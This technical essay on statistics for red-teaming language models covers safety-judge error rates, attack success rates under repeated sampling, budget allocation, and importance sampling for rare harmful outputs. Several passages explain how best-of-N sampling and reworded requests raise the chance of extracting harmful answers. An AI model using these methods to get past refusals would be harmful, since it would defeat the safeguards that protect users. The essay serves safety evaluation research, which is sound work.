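| Judge | Harmful responses missed, of 48 | Harmless responses flagged, of 992 | False-alarm rate | At least one false alarm in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
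| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 | 0.6% | 45% |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, with stated criteria | 9 | 8 | 0.8% | 56% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 20 | 2.0% | 87% |
| Search for refusal phrases | 7 | 27 | 2.7% | 94% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 35 | 45 | 4.5% | 99% |

Even the judge with the fewest false alarms would give a perfectly safe model an ASR@100 of 45% on these assumptions. The true figures are probably lower, especially for OpenAI's moderation service. It scores the response without the request, and at least 32 of its false alarms were apparent refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons. With 100 tries per request, it would probably flag responses to those same requests repeatedly and never flag responses to many others.

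The judges' errors also affected the comparison between the two models. The human labels show little difference between them, and six of the eight judges put them within one percentage point of each other. The HarmBench classifier gave 4.4% for Llama 2 and 1.9% for Llama 3, largely because it missed fake news and fake reviews written by Llama 3. OpenAI's service gave 3.5% and 7.7%, largely because it flagged Llama 3's refusals. Two papers, each using one of these judges, could therefore reach opposite conclusions about which model is safer. Only the gap measured by OpenAI's service remained statistically significant after Wan and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons. The study's other attack was far more successful according to all eight judges, by between 58 and 91 percentage points, so a large enough difference can appear whichever judge is used.

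Some of this disagreement comes from different views of harm rather than from error. When asked for fake news, Llama 3 once wrote an absurd story about pirates who demanded a victim's underwear. Two judges flagged it as violent, and two others treated it as parody. Wan and colleagues distinguish whether the model did what the request asked from whether its answer could plausibly cause harm, and judges weigh the two differently. The measured rate of harm also depends on the cutoff. When a judge rated responses from 1 to 5, the attack success rate was 4.6% if scores of 3 or more counted and 1.3% if only 5s did. Of the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, only five developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none.

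The human labels are only a reference point. They come from one person, who had written the guideline after a pilot round, and another annotator might have labeled some of the 112 disputed responses differently. The choice of judge model also doesn't fully explain the disagreement. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compared six scoring methods that used the same underlying judge model, and their agreement with human labels still differed substantially. The best of them added structure to the assessment, which suggests that judging an answer part by part works better than asking for one overall verdict.

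### Ten verdicts instead of one

Judges can contradict their own earlier verdicts, so Monteuuis and colleagues propose counting a jailbreak as successful only if the judge returns a verdict of "harmful" in all k evaluations. They tested four attacks on five open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, using two versions of Llama Guard as judges. Requiring ten "harmful" verdicts instead of one lowered the attack success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points in all 11 combinations they report. For one attack, PAIR, the rate fell from 96% to 80%.

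When they set the judge's temperature to zero, ten verdicts gave exactly the same ASR as one. They conclude that randomness in the judge caused the whole decline. The result also suggests that all ten verdicts were on the same saved response. If the model had written a new answer for each verdict at a temperature above zero, some prompts would have produced harm on only some tries, and the ASR should have fallen even with a deterministic judge. The paper isn't clear about this, since one passage describes repeated calls to the judge and another mentions generating the response again. If the response did stay the same, the experiment measures the judge's consistency and doesn't test the complaint about the prompt that worked five times in ten.

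Requiring several harmful verdicts before counting a response as harmful lowers the ASR but doesn't necessarily make it more accurate. Monteuuis and colleagues describe the ASR from one verdict as biased upwards and recommend more than five verdicts for an unbiased figure. In their own illustration, a judge always flags seven of ten responses and flags each of the other three half the time. One verdict per response gives an average ASR of 85%. Requiring ten harmful verdicts gives 70%, because a borderline response is almost never flagged ten times in a row. The second figure is better only if the borderline responses are harmless. If they are harmful, the correct ASR is 100%, and the stricter rule makes the estimate worse. Even a harmful response that the judge flags 90% of the time would be flagged on all ten verdicts only 35% of the time. Repeated verdicts also don't correct a judge that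 makes the same mistake on every call, since it will flag a harmless response all ten times.

The experiment is also small. The main text mentions a set of ten prompts, on which one changed verdict changes the rate by ten percentage points, while an appendix gives confidence intervals for 1,000 prompts. The published rates are all even numbers, as they would be if ten prompts were run five times each. With 50 runs, a rate of 80% has a 95% confidence interval of about 67% to 89%, and the real uncertainty is larger because the runs reuse the same ten prompts. A rule that requires more verdicts can only lower the count, so the direction of the effect isn't in doubt, but its size might be quite different on another set of prompts.

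The all-of-k rule can also apply to fresh responses, a case analyzed in an appendix. A prompt produces harm k times in a row with probability p^k, so the expected ASR is E[p^k]. As k grows, this approaches the share of prompts that always produce harm, while the any-of-k rule behind ASR@k approaches the share that can ever produce harm. In the mixed model, the all-of-ten rate is 1.3%, compared with 26% for the any-of-ten rate.

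The relevant figure depends on what a person needs from the model. The all-of-k figure is relevant to someone who builds a product on a jailbreak and needs it to work every time, and to a researcher who wants to know whether a published prompt will work again in another laboratory. A user who wants one set of instructions needs only one success. If a developer quoted the 1.3% as the risk from persistent users of the mixed model, the estimate would be too low by a factor of 20.

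### Reviewing the hits

People can catch a judge's consistent mistakes without reading every response. Suppose a tester draws 100 responses to each of 300 requests, all with a p of 0.001, and uses the judge that catches all harm but wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers. Out of 30,000 responses, the judge will flag about 330, of which about 30 are harmful. One person can read those 330 in a few days and remove nearly all the false alarms.

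In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) did this on a large scale, collecting human labels for 6,642 responses that one automatic judge had flagged as harmful. By their counts, 1,437 were harmful and 5,205 harmless, so about 78% of the flags were false alarms. (The paper swaps the two percentages, but its remark that labels become rarer as the degree of harm rises fits the counts.) Their labelling rule favoured the judge, because it counted an answer that tried to comply as harmful even if its instructions wouldn't have worked.

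They then multiplied each attack's ASR by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that are truly harmful. In one comparison, this moved the top-ranked attack, a best-of-N attack, to last place. Best-of-N can draw up to 10,000 responses per request, which gives the judge thousands of chances to make a mistake.

The correction is too severe when a request has several flagged responses. If precision is 22% and mistakes are independent, a single flagged response is a real success 22% of the time, but at least one is real 71% of the time among five flagged responses and 92% of the time among ten. Schwinn and colleagues therefore advise testers to collect several flagged responses per request instead of stopping at the first. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) corrected its ASR@k by estimating the chance that at least one of the k responses was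 not a false alarm. Some rates dropped significantly. False alarms can inflate the gap between one try and many, but in that study repeated sampling still found far more harm than a single greedy response after the correction. Its rate often fell less than the single response's did, because most successful runs contained several harmful answers.

The title of Schwinn and colleagues' paper refers to four other judges, which were only slightly more accurate than chance on these responses. That finding is itself affected by selection, because one judge had already marked every response in the set as harmful, rightly or wrongly, so the set lacked the plain refusals that any judge gets right. The result shows that a second automatic judge is a poor check on responses the first has marked harmful, but not that judges are right only half the time in ordinary use. Using a panel of judges doesn't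 fully solve the problem either. On some requests the judges were almost unanimous and still disagreed with the human labels, and when three of them were wrong about a response, the fourth was much less accurate than usual.

Reviewing only the responses that an automatic judge marked as harmful leaves its misses uncorrected, and how much this matters varies between studies. *Defense-as-Skill* (2026), a study of attacks on AI agents, audited equal numbers of apparent successes and failures, and every mistake it found was a false success. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) found far more apparent misses (74) than apparent false alarms (10). Its reviewers then labelled those 84 responses again without seeing the earlier verdicts. They confirmed 58 of the misses and 8 of the false alarms, and agreed with the automatic judge in the other 18 cases. Human labels contain errors too, and a blind second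 reading is an easy way to find some of them.

A tester who knows the judge's error rates can instead correct the measured rate by solving the earlier formula for p:

p = (measured rate - FPR) / (TPR - FPR)

With a measured rate of 0.01099, a TPR of 1 and an FPR of 0.01, the correction formula gives the true rate of 0.001. A tester who believed the FPR was 0.009 would get 0.002, and one who believed it was 0.011 would get slightly less than zero. To estimate an FPR of about 1% with a standard error of 0.0005, the tester would need human labels for roughly 40,000 harmless responses. Reading the flagged responses is therefore better for rare harms, while the formula suits common ones, for which a small error in the FPR hardly matters. Because a judge's error rates can differ between models and between attacks, Chouldechova and colleagues recommend measuring and reporting them separately for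 each model and attack.

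## Should a test budget buy more prompts or more responses?

A tester with a budget of 3,000 responses could send 3,000 prompts once each, 30 prompts 100 times each, or anything in between. Even with a perfect judge, the best split depends on what the tester wants to estimate, how much a new prompt costs, and how much a run of harmless responses can prove.

### What a clean result proves

If a prompt has harm probability p, n independent responses are all harmless with probability (1 - p)^n. When that probability is below 5%, a clean result would be a surprise, so the tester can rule out values of p that large with 95% confidence. The limit is the p for which (1 - p)^n is exactly 0.05:

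upper limit on p = 1 - 0.05^(1/n)

| Harmless responses in a row, n | 95% upper limit on p | Implied upper limit on 100-try risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 100% |
| 10 | 26% | 100% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 26% |
| 10,000 | 0.030% | 3.0% |

With about 30 or more responses, the limit is close to 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is -2.996. For the same reason, a tester needs about 3/p responses to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful response. For a prompt with p = 0.01, the exact number is 299.

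As the last column of the table shows, 100 clean responses do not rule out a 100-try risk as high as 95%, because a prompt with a p of 3% would give 100 clean responses one time in 20. To show with 95% confidence that the 100-try risk is below 5%, a tester needs about 5,840 clean responses to one prompt.

An estimate based on only a few harmful responses is also imprecise. If 10 of 10,000 responses are harmful, the estimate is 0.1% and the 95% interval runs from 0.048% to 0.18%. Angell and colleagues use this example to warn about their own reference figures (their paper misprints the upper limit as 0.018%). The interval is calculated with the Clopper-Pearson method, which allows a 2.5% chance of error on each side. With this method, the upper limit after 100 harmless responses is 3.6% instead of 3.0%.

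A clean result on 300 responses to one prompt limits that prompt's p to 1%, while one clean response to each of 300 randomly drawn prompts limits the population's average p to 1%. The arithmetic is the same, but neither result implies the other. If the tester wants a limit that holds for every prompt at once, he must also allow for 300 chances of being wrong. Ten clean responses to each of 300 prompts limit p to 26% for any one prompt chosen in advance, but only to about 58% for every prompt at once.

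### The variance of an average

Suppose a tester draws m prompts at random from a population, collects n responses to each, and reports the share of responses that are harmful. Both the choice of prompts and the randomness in the model's sampling can make this share differ from the average across the whole population.

Let V_b be the variance of p between prompts, and let V_w be the average of p(1 - p), the variance of one verdict within a prompt. Averaging over m independent prompts divides V_b by m. Averaging over all the responses divides V_w by their number, mn. The two errors are uncorrelated, so their variances add:

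variance of the estimate = V_b/m + V_w/(mn)

More prompts shrink both terms of the variance, while more responses per prompt shrink only the second. Evan Miller applied this decomposition to language-model tests in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024). In his example, the chance of success is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across prompts, so V_b is 1/12 and V_w is 1/6. Compared with one response per prompt, two cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number can cut it by more than two thirds.

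In the mixed model from earlier, where p follows Beta(0.1, 0.9), V_b and V_w are both 0.045. The model's true average is 10%, and the table gives the standard error in estimating that average, in percentage points.

| Responses per prompt | With 300 prompts | With 1,500 responses in all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 20 | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Unlimited | 1.2 | |

If a test is limited to 300 prompts, sampling five responses to each removes most of the error that repeated sampling can remove. But if the limit is 1,500 responses in total, sampling several per prompt increases the error because the test covers fewer prompts. For a different statistic, *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) also finds that one response per prompt gives the lowest variance when only responses count against the budget.

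Miller warns against treating repeated responses to the same prompt as if they came from separate prompts. A tester who did this with five responses to each of 300 prompts would calculate a standard error of 0.8 points from the 1,500 verdicts, instead of the correct 1.3.

He also advises against lowering the temperature to make results steadier. On a true/false test where the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1, greedy decoding turns every chance above a half into 1 and every chance below it into 0. V_w falls to 0, but V_b triples from 1/12 to 1/4. With one answer per question, the total variance is 1/4 either way, but under greedy decoding the tester can no longer reduce it by asking each question again.

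### What a prompt costs

In practice, prompts aren't free. Someone has to write a realistic request, check that it really breaks the developer's rules, and perhaps consult an expert. Let c_p be the cost of a prompt and c_s the cost of one response, including the judge. Each prompt with its n responses costs c_p + n·c_s, so a budget B pays for B/(c_p + n·c_s) prompts. Substituting this for m gives

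variance = (V_b + V_w/n) × (c_p + n·c_s) / B

Multiplying out the brackets leaves two terms that depend on n. One is V_b·c_s·n, which grows with n, and the other is V_w·c_p/n, which shrinks. Their sum is smallest where they are equal:

best n = sqrt(c_p·V_w / (c_s·V_b))

If the formula gives less than 1, the tester should take one response. For the mixed model, V_w and V_b are equal and cancel, so if a prompt costs $20 and a response costs 5 cents, the best n is the square root of 400, which is 20. The choice needn't be exact. The variance would be only 10% above the minimum with five responses per prompt and 15% above it with a hundred, but 82% above it with one.

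In the all-or-nothing model, the within-prompt variance V_w is zero, so repeating a prompt adds no information. The tester could send a single prompt repeatedly in the even model, because the between-prompt variance V_b is zero. A pilot with two responses per prompt can help the tester find out which case applies. If a prompt draws a harmful response with probability p, its two verdicts differ with probability 2p(1 - p), so half the share of prompts with split verdicts estimates V_w. Subtracting that estimate from the total variance of a single verdict, μ(1 - μ), where μ is the overall rate of harmful responses, gives V_b.

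*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) divided a budget in roughly this way, using a pilot of 30 items to decide whether to add items, new versions of the prompt, or repeated calls. Differences between items accounted for about 80% of the variance in the final estimate. The resulting plan added the 170 remaining items first and then new prompt versions. An alternative plan made one call per item, and its error stopped falling once it had used every item.

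### When the list of prompts is the target

So far the prompts have been a sample from a wider population. If the tester cares only about the prompts on his list and sends all of them, choosing prompts adds no error, so V_b drops out of the formula and leaves V_w/(mn). For 300 prompts from the mixed model, the standard error is then 1.2 points with one response per prompt, 0.5 with five and 0.3 with twenty, and it approaches zero as n grows.

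When a tester can send only M prompts, chosen at random from a fixed list of N, *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) multiplies the between-prompt term of the variance by 1 - M/N. With 300 responses and a list of 300 prompts, sending every prompt once gives an error of 1.2 points, while sending a random half of them twice gives 1.7. It is therefore better to send every prompt once before repeating any.

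The right target depends on the claim. A developer checking whether a repair works on 300 reported jailbreaks has a fixed list of prompts. A claim that a model gives harmful answers to 2% of dangerous requests also covers requests that weren't tested, so collecting more responses to the tested ones supports it only up to a point. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), Sida Wang of Meta makes the same distinction and argues that most benchmarks should be treated as samples from a wider population of questions, though he accepts a fixed list for cases such as a driving-theory test with published questions.

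Safety testers often have little choice but to repeat prompts, because the public lists of harmful prompts are short. Beyer and colleagues say these lists usually contain 100 to 500 prompts, and they cite studies that used only 40 or 50. A tester who has used up a list could write new prompts, but repeating the old ones is much easier.

Repeating prompts helps more when the aim is to compare two models on the same prompts. The relevant between-prompt variance is then that of the difference in p, which is small if both models tend to give harmful answers to the same prompts. Suppose an updated version of the mixed model has the same spread of p, and its values correlate with the old ones at 0.9. The between-prompt variance of the difference is 0.009, and the within-prompt variance is 0.09, ten times as much. With 300 prompts, going from one response to ten per model cuts the standard error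 of the difference from 1.8 points to 0.8. For the average of a single model, the same increase would cut the standard error only from 1.7 points to 1.3.

Wang measured these variances for many pairs of models and found that the error from sampling answers was typically larger than the error from choosing questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems released with Codex, a tester who ignores the pairing and takes one answer per problem needs a gap of about 11 points between two typical models for statistical significance. With paired comparison and many answers per problem, 2 to 4 points are enough. These results mainly concern programming and mathematics. On safety prompts that both models nearly always refuse, both variances would be much smaller, so these methods would reduce the error by less.

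### Repeated tries need repeated responses

The argument for one response per prompt fails when a tester wants to estimate the k-try risk, because an unbiased estimate requires at least k responses per prompt, as shown earlier. To estimate the mixed model's average 10-try risk, which is 26%, a tester with a budget of 3,000 responses should take ten from each of 300 prompts, which gives a standard error of 2.5 points. Taking twenty from each of 150 prompts raises the error to 3.3 points. Taking one from each of 3,000 prompts would only narrow the risk to between 10% and 65%.

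The number of responses needed grows with k, the number of tries per prompt. Measuring the 100-try risk on 300 prompts without further assumptions takes 30,000 responses and a judge reliable enough to grade them.

Attackers face a similar choice between improving a prompt and sampling more answers to it. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* found that adding repeated sampling to existing attacks raised their success rates by up to 37% and made them up to 100 times as efficient.

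### Ten attempts at each task

A network of public bodies from Singapore, the United Kingdom, Japan and elsewhere studied this question for AI agents, which are language models that use tools over many steps. In one part of *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), they ran two unnamed open models on hacking puzzles, 40 from the Cybench benchmark and 79 easier ones from Intercode. Each agent made ten attempts at every puzzle, at a temperature of 0.7.

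The uncertainty in the success rate fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off, and ten attempts were not significantly better than five. The variance formula predicts a curve of this shape. The part of the standard error that comes from sampling falls to 45% of its original size after five attempts and to 32% after ten. An attempt could use up to 2.5 million tokens, which makes c_s higher than it is for a chatbot's reply and is another reason to stop early.

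Five attempts were enough to estimate the average success rate, but not every measure of success. On Intercode, one model sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed on 45 of the 79 puzzles, and the other did so on 39. The results after ten attempts therefore differ greatly depending on whether an agent needs to succeed at least once or on a typical attempt, and Seah and colleagues suggest that future exercises consider pass@k.

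Repetition also didn't correct for faulty puzzles. Both models failed one Intercode task on all ten attempts, and the testers found in the transcripts that a network fault in the test environment had kept an agent from downloading a file. In another task, the instructions gave the wrong name for a file, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. The exercise measured skill at hacking puzzles, not willingness to do harm, but a safety prompt with a mistake in it would waste repeated responses in the same way, because they would all be answers to the same faulty prompt.

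To find a majority label, Larsen recommends one response per request under greedy decoding, three at low temperatures and more at higher temperatures, so the recommended number rises with V_w.

### Twenty-five ways to ask

A new prompt can be a rewording of an existing request. Angell and colleagues had xAI's Grok-3 write 25 rewordings of each StrongREJECT request, of the sort that different users might type. Grok-3 refused to reword four requests about biosecurity, which left 309 requests and 7,725 rewordings. They then estimated p for each rewording with a method that needs far fewer samples than simply repeating the prompt.

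The rewordings mostly kept the meaning, yet they often changed p by several orders of magnitude. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated p was about one in a million with the original wording and 0.19 with the most harmful of the 25 rewordings. On the same question, the estimate rose from about one in eight million to 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B, and from 0.0002 to 0.45 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

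These are the most extreme of 25 estimates for each model. A typical rewording changes p by less, and the highest of many estimates tends to overstate the true value. But picking the highest estimates can't explain the whole effect, because harmful answers appeared sooner when Angell and colleagues sampled directly from the riskiest rewordings.

The result is a strong argument against using the whole test budget on one wording. Ten thousand Phi-4 responses to the original question would have had about a 1% chance of including a harmful one. A single response to each of the 25 rewordings would have had at least a 19% chance.

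Wordings add a level to the variance formula. With m requests, v wordings of each and n responses to each wording, it becomes

variance = V_request/m + V_wording/(mv) + V_w/(mvn)

If the total number of responses per request, vn, is fixed, increasing v shrinks the middle term and leaves the last term unchanged. So if a language model can write rewordings at almost no cost, and the tester wants the average over the ways people ask, five wordings with one response each are better than one wording with five responses. Miller's warning applies here too, because rewordings of one request form a cluster, and treating them as independent prompts makes the error look too small. On a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, he found that the correct standard error was three times the naive one.

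Rewording also changes the k-try risk. Suppose a request has 25 wordings, one with a p of 0.2 and the rest with a p of zero. A user who picks one wording at random and sends it 100 times has a 4% chance of getting a harmful answer, since he succeeds only if he picked the bad wording. A user who picks a wording at random for each try has a 0.8% chance each time and a 55% chance over 100 tries. Measuring the risk from users who rephrase therefore requires both more wordings and more responses.

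### Spending the budget in stages

Giving every prompt the same number of responses is simple but often wasteful. After a few tries, a prompt that has produced only harmful answers may need no more tries, while one with mixed answers remains uncertain. *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) proposes a small first pass over all questions, then a second pass that divides responses among the questions in proportion to the standard deviation each showed in the first. This rule, called Neyman allocation, minimises the error of the average over a fixed list of questions.

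For yes/no verdicts, Neyman allocation gives the most responses to prompts with a p near 0.5. If the tester knew every p in the mixed model, this allocation would cut the standard error for 1,500 responses to a fixed list of 300 prompts from 0.55 points to 0.34. The error for the wider population would fall only from 1.34 points to 1.27, because most of it comes from the choice of prompts.

In practice, the tester has to estimate the standard deviations, and the simple version of the rule fails when harm is rare. If a prompt's five first-pass answers are all harmless, its observed standard deviation is zero, so it gets no more responses. In the mixed model, this would happen to 79% of prompts, including most of those with a small but nonzero p. The tester can avoid this by reserving some responses for every prompt.

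The best way to divide a budget also depends on which error the test is meant to reduce. In *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget*, Saha, Wagde and Kveton (2026) divide repeated calls to a judge among many answers to reduce the largest error on any single answer. For that goal, each answer's share must be proportional to its variance rather than its standard deviation, so the most variable answers get even more calls. In tests on two sets of human ratings, their method had a smaller worst error than equal shares for the same budget.

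For the 100-try risk, the second pass should go mostly to prompts that have produced only harmless answers, which Neyman allocation would give no further responses. In the mixed model after ten responses per prompt, a prompt with one harmful answer already has an expected 100-try risk of about 93%, so further responses can change little. Prompts with ten harmless answers have an expected risk of 21%. That figure is an average over many prompts that are nearly safe and some that would fail within a hundred tries, and only more responses can tell them apart.

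In *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, Kher, Wu and colleagues (2025) choose the next prompt after each response. They start with a prior for each prompt, a curve showing which values of p seem plausible before testing, and update it with each verdict. They then pick the prompt whose next response should most reduce the uncertainty about how many prompts have a probability above a chosen threshold. On two sets of agent tasks, this took 43–44% fewer responses than giving every prompt the same number. On the 100 harmful prompts of JailbreakBench, tested with GPT-4o mini, it helped little because the model treated nearly all of them alike.

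This failure matters more for safety than the successes do. A well-trained model refuses nearly everything in the first pass, so the tester learns little about where to look next. The prior also strongly affects the estimates when harm is rare. With a flat prior, which treats all values of p from 0 to 1 as equally plausible, a prompt still has an expected p of 8.3% after ten harmless responses. A perfectly safe model would then appear to have an average p of 8.3% across the list.

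A tester who wants to know how many responses it takes to get an unsafe one can also save money by skipping some of the prompts expected to need the most responses. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) chooses prompts at random, with a probability inversely proportional to the square root of the number of responses each is expected to need. A prompt expected to need 100 times as many responses as another is a tenth as likely to be chosen. Any average over the chosen prompts must then give more weight to those that were less likely to be chosen.

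### Stopping at the first harmful response

The most common adaptive rule is to keep sampling until the model gives a harmful answer. If that happens on response N, it seems natural to report a harm probability of 1/N. On average, this estimate is too high:

average of 1/N = p × ln(1/p) / (1 - p)

For p = 0.01 the average report is 0.047, nearly five times the true rate. The average exceeds p because the first response is harmful with probability p, and the tester then reports 1. This case alone contributes p to the average, and every other outcome adds to it because its report is also positive. The ratio of the average to p grows as harm becomes rarer, and reaches nine at p = 0.0001.

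The tester can correct this by continuing until the second harmful response and leaving that response out of the count. If the second harmful response is response N, the tester reports 1/(N - 1). The probability of stopping at response N is (N - 1) × p² × (1 - p)^(N - 2). Multiplying this by 1/(N - 1) and summing over all N gives an average estimate of exactly p. More generally, a tester who stops at the r-th harmful response, where r is at least 2, should report (r - 1)/(N - 1).

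Stopping at the second harmful response gives an unbiased but very noisy estimate of p, with a standard deviation of almost twice p when p is 0.01. Stopping at the eleventh reduces the standard deviation to about a third of p, but takes 1,100 responses on average. A fixed sample of 1,100 responses would be about as precise. A tester who wants to know how many tries an attacker needs can instead stop at the first harmful response and average N, the number of responses drawn, over several runs, since N is an unbiased estimate of 1/p.

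Pooling responses across prompts can instead make the estimate too low. Suppose a tester samples up to ten responses per prompt, stops early if one is harmful, and tests 100 prompts under the all-or-nothing model. Ten prompts produce harm on the first response, so they use ten responses in total. The other 90 never produce harm and use 900. The pooled rate is 10 harmful answers in 910 responses, or 1.1%, although the average p is 10%, because nearly all the responses came from safe prompts. The share of prompts with a harmful answer, 10%, still correctly estimates the 10-try risk.

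Stopping rules can also make a clean result misleading. A tester who dismisses each harmful answer as a glitch and restarts his count will eventually get 100 harmless responses in a row. If p is just above 3%, a single run of 100 has a 5% chance of being clean, but ten runs have a 40% chance of including at least one clean run. Kher and colleagues note that the usual confidence intervals assume a sample size fixed in advance. A tester who claims that p is below 3% therefore needs to report every run he started, including the ones that failed.

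## How can a very small harm probability be measured?

When harm is rare enough, no division of an ordinary test budget will measure it well. A tester who draws n responses to one prompt estimates p with a standard deviation of sqrt(p(1 - p)/n). Dividing this by p gives the relative standard error, which for small p is very nearly

1 / sqrt(np)

The relative error depends only on np, the expected number of harmful responses. It is about 32% when that number is ten and 10% when it is a hundred. To expect a hundred harmful responses, the tester needs a million responses if p is 0.0001 and a hundred million if p is 0.000001.

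### Sampling from a more harmful model

Importance sampling is an old remedy for this problem, with uses in finance and manufacturing. The tester samples from an altered model that gives harmful answers more often, and then corrects for the alteration. He must be able to calculate the probability of any response y under both models. Call it P(y) for the real model and Q(y) for the altered one. The procedure has four steps:

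1. Draw n responses from the altered model.
2. Have the judge mark each response as harmful or harmless.
3. Give each harmful response the weight P(y)/Q(y), and each harmless one a weight of 0.
4. Add up the weights and divide by n.

Suppose the real model can give only one harmful response to a prompt, with probability 0.0001, and the altered model gives that response with probability 0.2. The response's weight is the ratio of these probabilities, 0.0001/0.2 = 0.0005. In 100 responses from the altered model, the tester expects 20 harmful ones, which give an estimate of 20 × 0.0005/100 = 0.0001. If 24 are harmful, the estimate is 0.00012. The relative standard error is 20% with 100 responses and 10% with 400. Plain sampling from the real model needs about a million responses to reach 10%.

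The estimate is unbiased whatever the altered model is like, provided it meets one condition. In a single draw, a harmful response y appears with probability Q(y) and then counts as P(y)/Q(y), so it contributes

Q(y) × P(y)/Q(y) = P(y)

to the average. Adding up P(y) over all harmful responses gives p, and averaging n draws doesn't change the mean.

The estimate is correct on average only if the altered model can give every harmful response that the real model can give. Harmful responses for which Q(y) is zero never appear in the sample, so the estimate is too low on average by their total probability under the real model. An unrestricted softmax meets this condition, but a top-k or top-p limit on the altered model can break it. Harmful responses that only the altered model can give don't bias the estimate, because their weight is zero.

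### A few huge weights

An unbiased estimate can still be useless if it varies too much. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the variance into two parts. Divided by p², it is

(1/n) × [(1 - r)/r + D/r]

where r is the share of the altered model's responses that are harmful, and D is the variance of the weights among those harmful responses, divided by the square of their mean. The first part shrinks as harm becomes commoner, and the second is zero if all harmful responses have the same weight. The ideal altered model would give only harmful responses, in the same proportions as the real model. Every weight would then equal p, and one response would be enough. But a tester would have to know p to build it.

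An altered model that makes some kinds of harm much commoner than others has a large D. Suppose the real model has two harmful responses:

| Response | Real model | Altered model | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.00005 | 0.2 | 0.00025 |
| B | 0.00005 | 0.00001 | 5 |

With 500 responses, B does not appear in 99.5% of runs, and the estimate in those runs is about 0.00005, half the true value. In the other runs, B usually appears once and adds 5/500, or 0.01, which makes the estimate about 100 times the true value. The estimate is correct on average across runs, but its relative standard error is about 700%, compared with about 450% for plain sampling with 500 responses. Sampling from this altered model is therefore a less precise way to measure p, even though the altered model gives harmful responses 2,000 times as often as the real one.

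The tester will usually see no sign of a problem, because in nearly every run all the harmful responses have the same weight, as they would with the ideal model. Yang and colleagues warn that the tester can't use the observed weights to confirm coverage of harmful responses that nobody has seen. As a partial safeguard, the tester can draw each whole response from the real model with, say, a 10% chance and from the altered model otherwise. No weight can then exceed 10, so in the worst case the tester needs ten times as many responses as with plain sampling.

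### Five hundred responses instead of ten thousand

Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to the five models and 313 StrongREJECT requests that they had also sampled 10,000 times each. They made a less safe version of each model and had two ways to keep it close to the original. They could mix the original model's probabilities into every token choice, and they could also switch back to the original model after the first few tokens. After the switch, tokens are drawn with the original model's probabilities, so only the opening affects the importance weight. They tuned these settings on a tenth of the requests and then used a single altered version of each model.

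Estimates from 1,000 altered responses generally agreed with the 10,000-response figures. The paper reports that the method reduces the number of responses needed by a factor of 10 to 20, and that 500 responses can estimate probabilities of around 0.0001. At that probability, a sample of 500 unaltered responses would contain no harmful ones 95% of the time.

The comparison is weakest where harm is rarest, which is where the method would be most useful. At p = 0.0001 the reference figure has a relative error of 100%, so agreement with it can confirm little more than the order of magnitude. Angell and colleagues also left out every request whose reference figure was zero, about 82% of requests for Olmo 3. This distorts the comparison for requests just below the limit. A request with a p of 0.00001 is included only if at least one of its 10,000 responses was harmful, and its reference figure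 is then at least 0.0001, so a perfect estimate would look at least ten times too low.

A different check indicates that the estimates do find the riskier prompts. For each of 100 requests, the researchers took the rewording with the highest estimated p and drew 100 responses from the real model. The share of requests with at least one harmful response rose from 11% with the original wordings to 61% with the rewordings for Llama 3.1 8B, from 5% to 31% for Phi-4, and from 17% to 64% for Qwen 2.5 7B.

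The smallest estimates need more caution. For a question about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, the estimated p was 5 × 10^-12 for Phi-4 and zero for Qwen 2.5 7B. No feasible amount of plain sampling could confirm either figure. Both are more likely to be too low than too high, because the total leaves out any harmful response that wasn't in the sample.

Angell and colleagues also measured sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination (making up facts) in Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They used 20 harmless but leading prompts for each trait, such as a question about the mating habits of a tree octopus. A larger language model scored each response from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and a response counted as showing the trait if both scores were at least 50. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample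 size. It helped more with sycophancy, the rarer trait, as the variance formula would suggest.

### Less favourable tests

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) compared this method with one of their own in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. They used 1,024 responses per run and averaged five runs for each of three requests to Llama 3.1 8B. The last column gives the typical error of plain sampling with the same number of responses, calculated from the formula at the start of this section.

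| Request about | p from 10,000 responses | Importance sampling | Error | Typical error of plain sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 0.0259 | 0.0179 | 31% | 9% |
| Hate or harassment | 0.0379 | 0.0213 | 44% | 7% |
| Illegal goods | 0.0025 | 0.0057 | 129% | 28% |

Plain sampling would probably have done better in all three cases. But the altered model was meant to give harmful answers more often than the real model, and in these runs it gave them less often on the disinformation request, only 2.3% of the time. The result is therefore weak evidence about how a well-chosen altered model would perform. Harmful answers were also common enough in all three cases for plain sampling to be practical.

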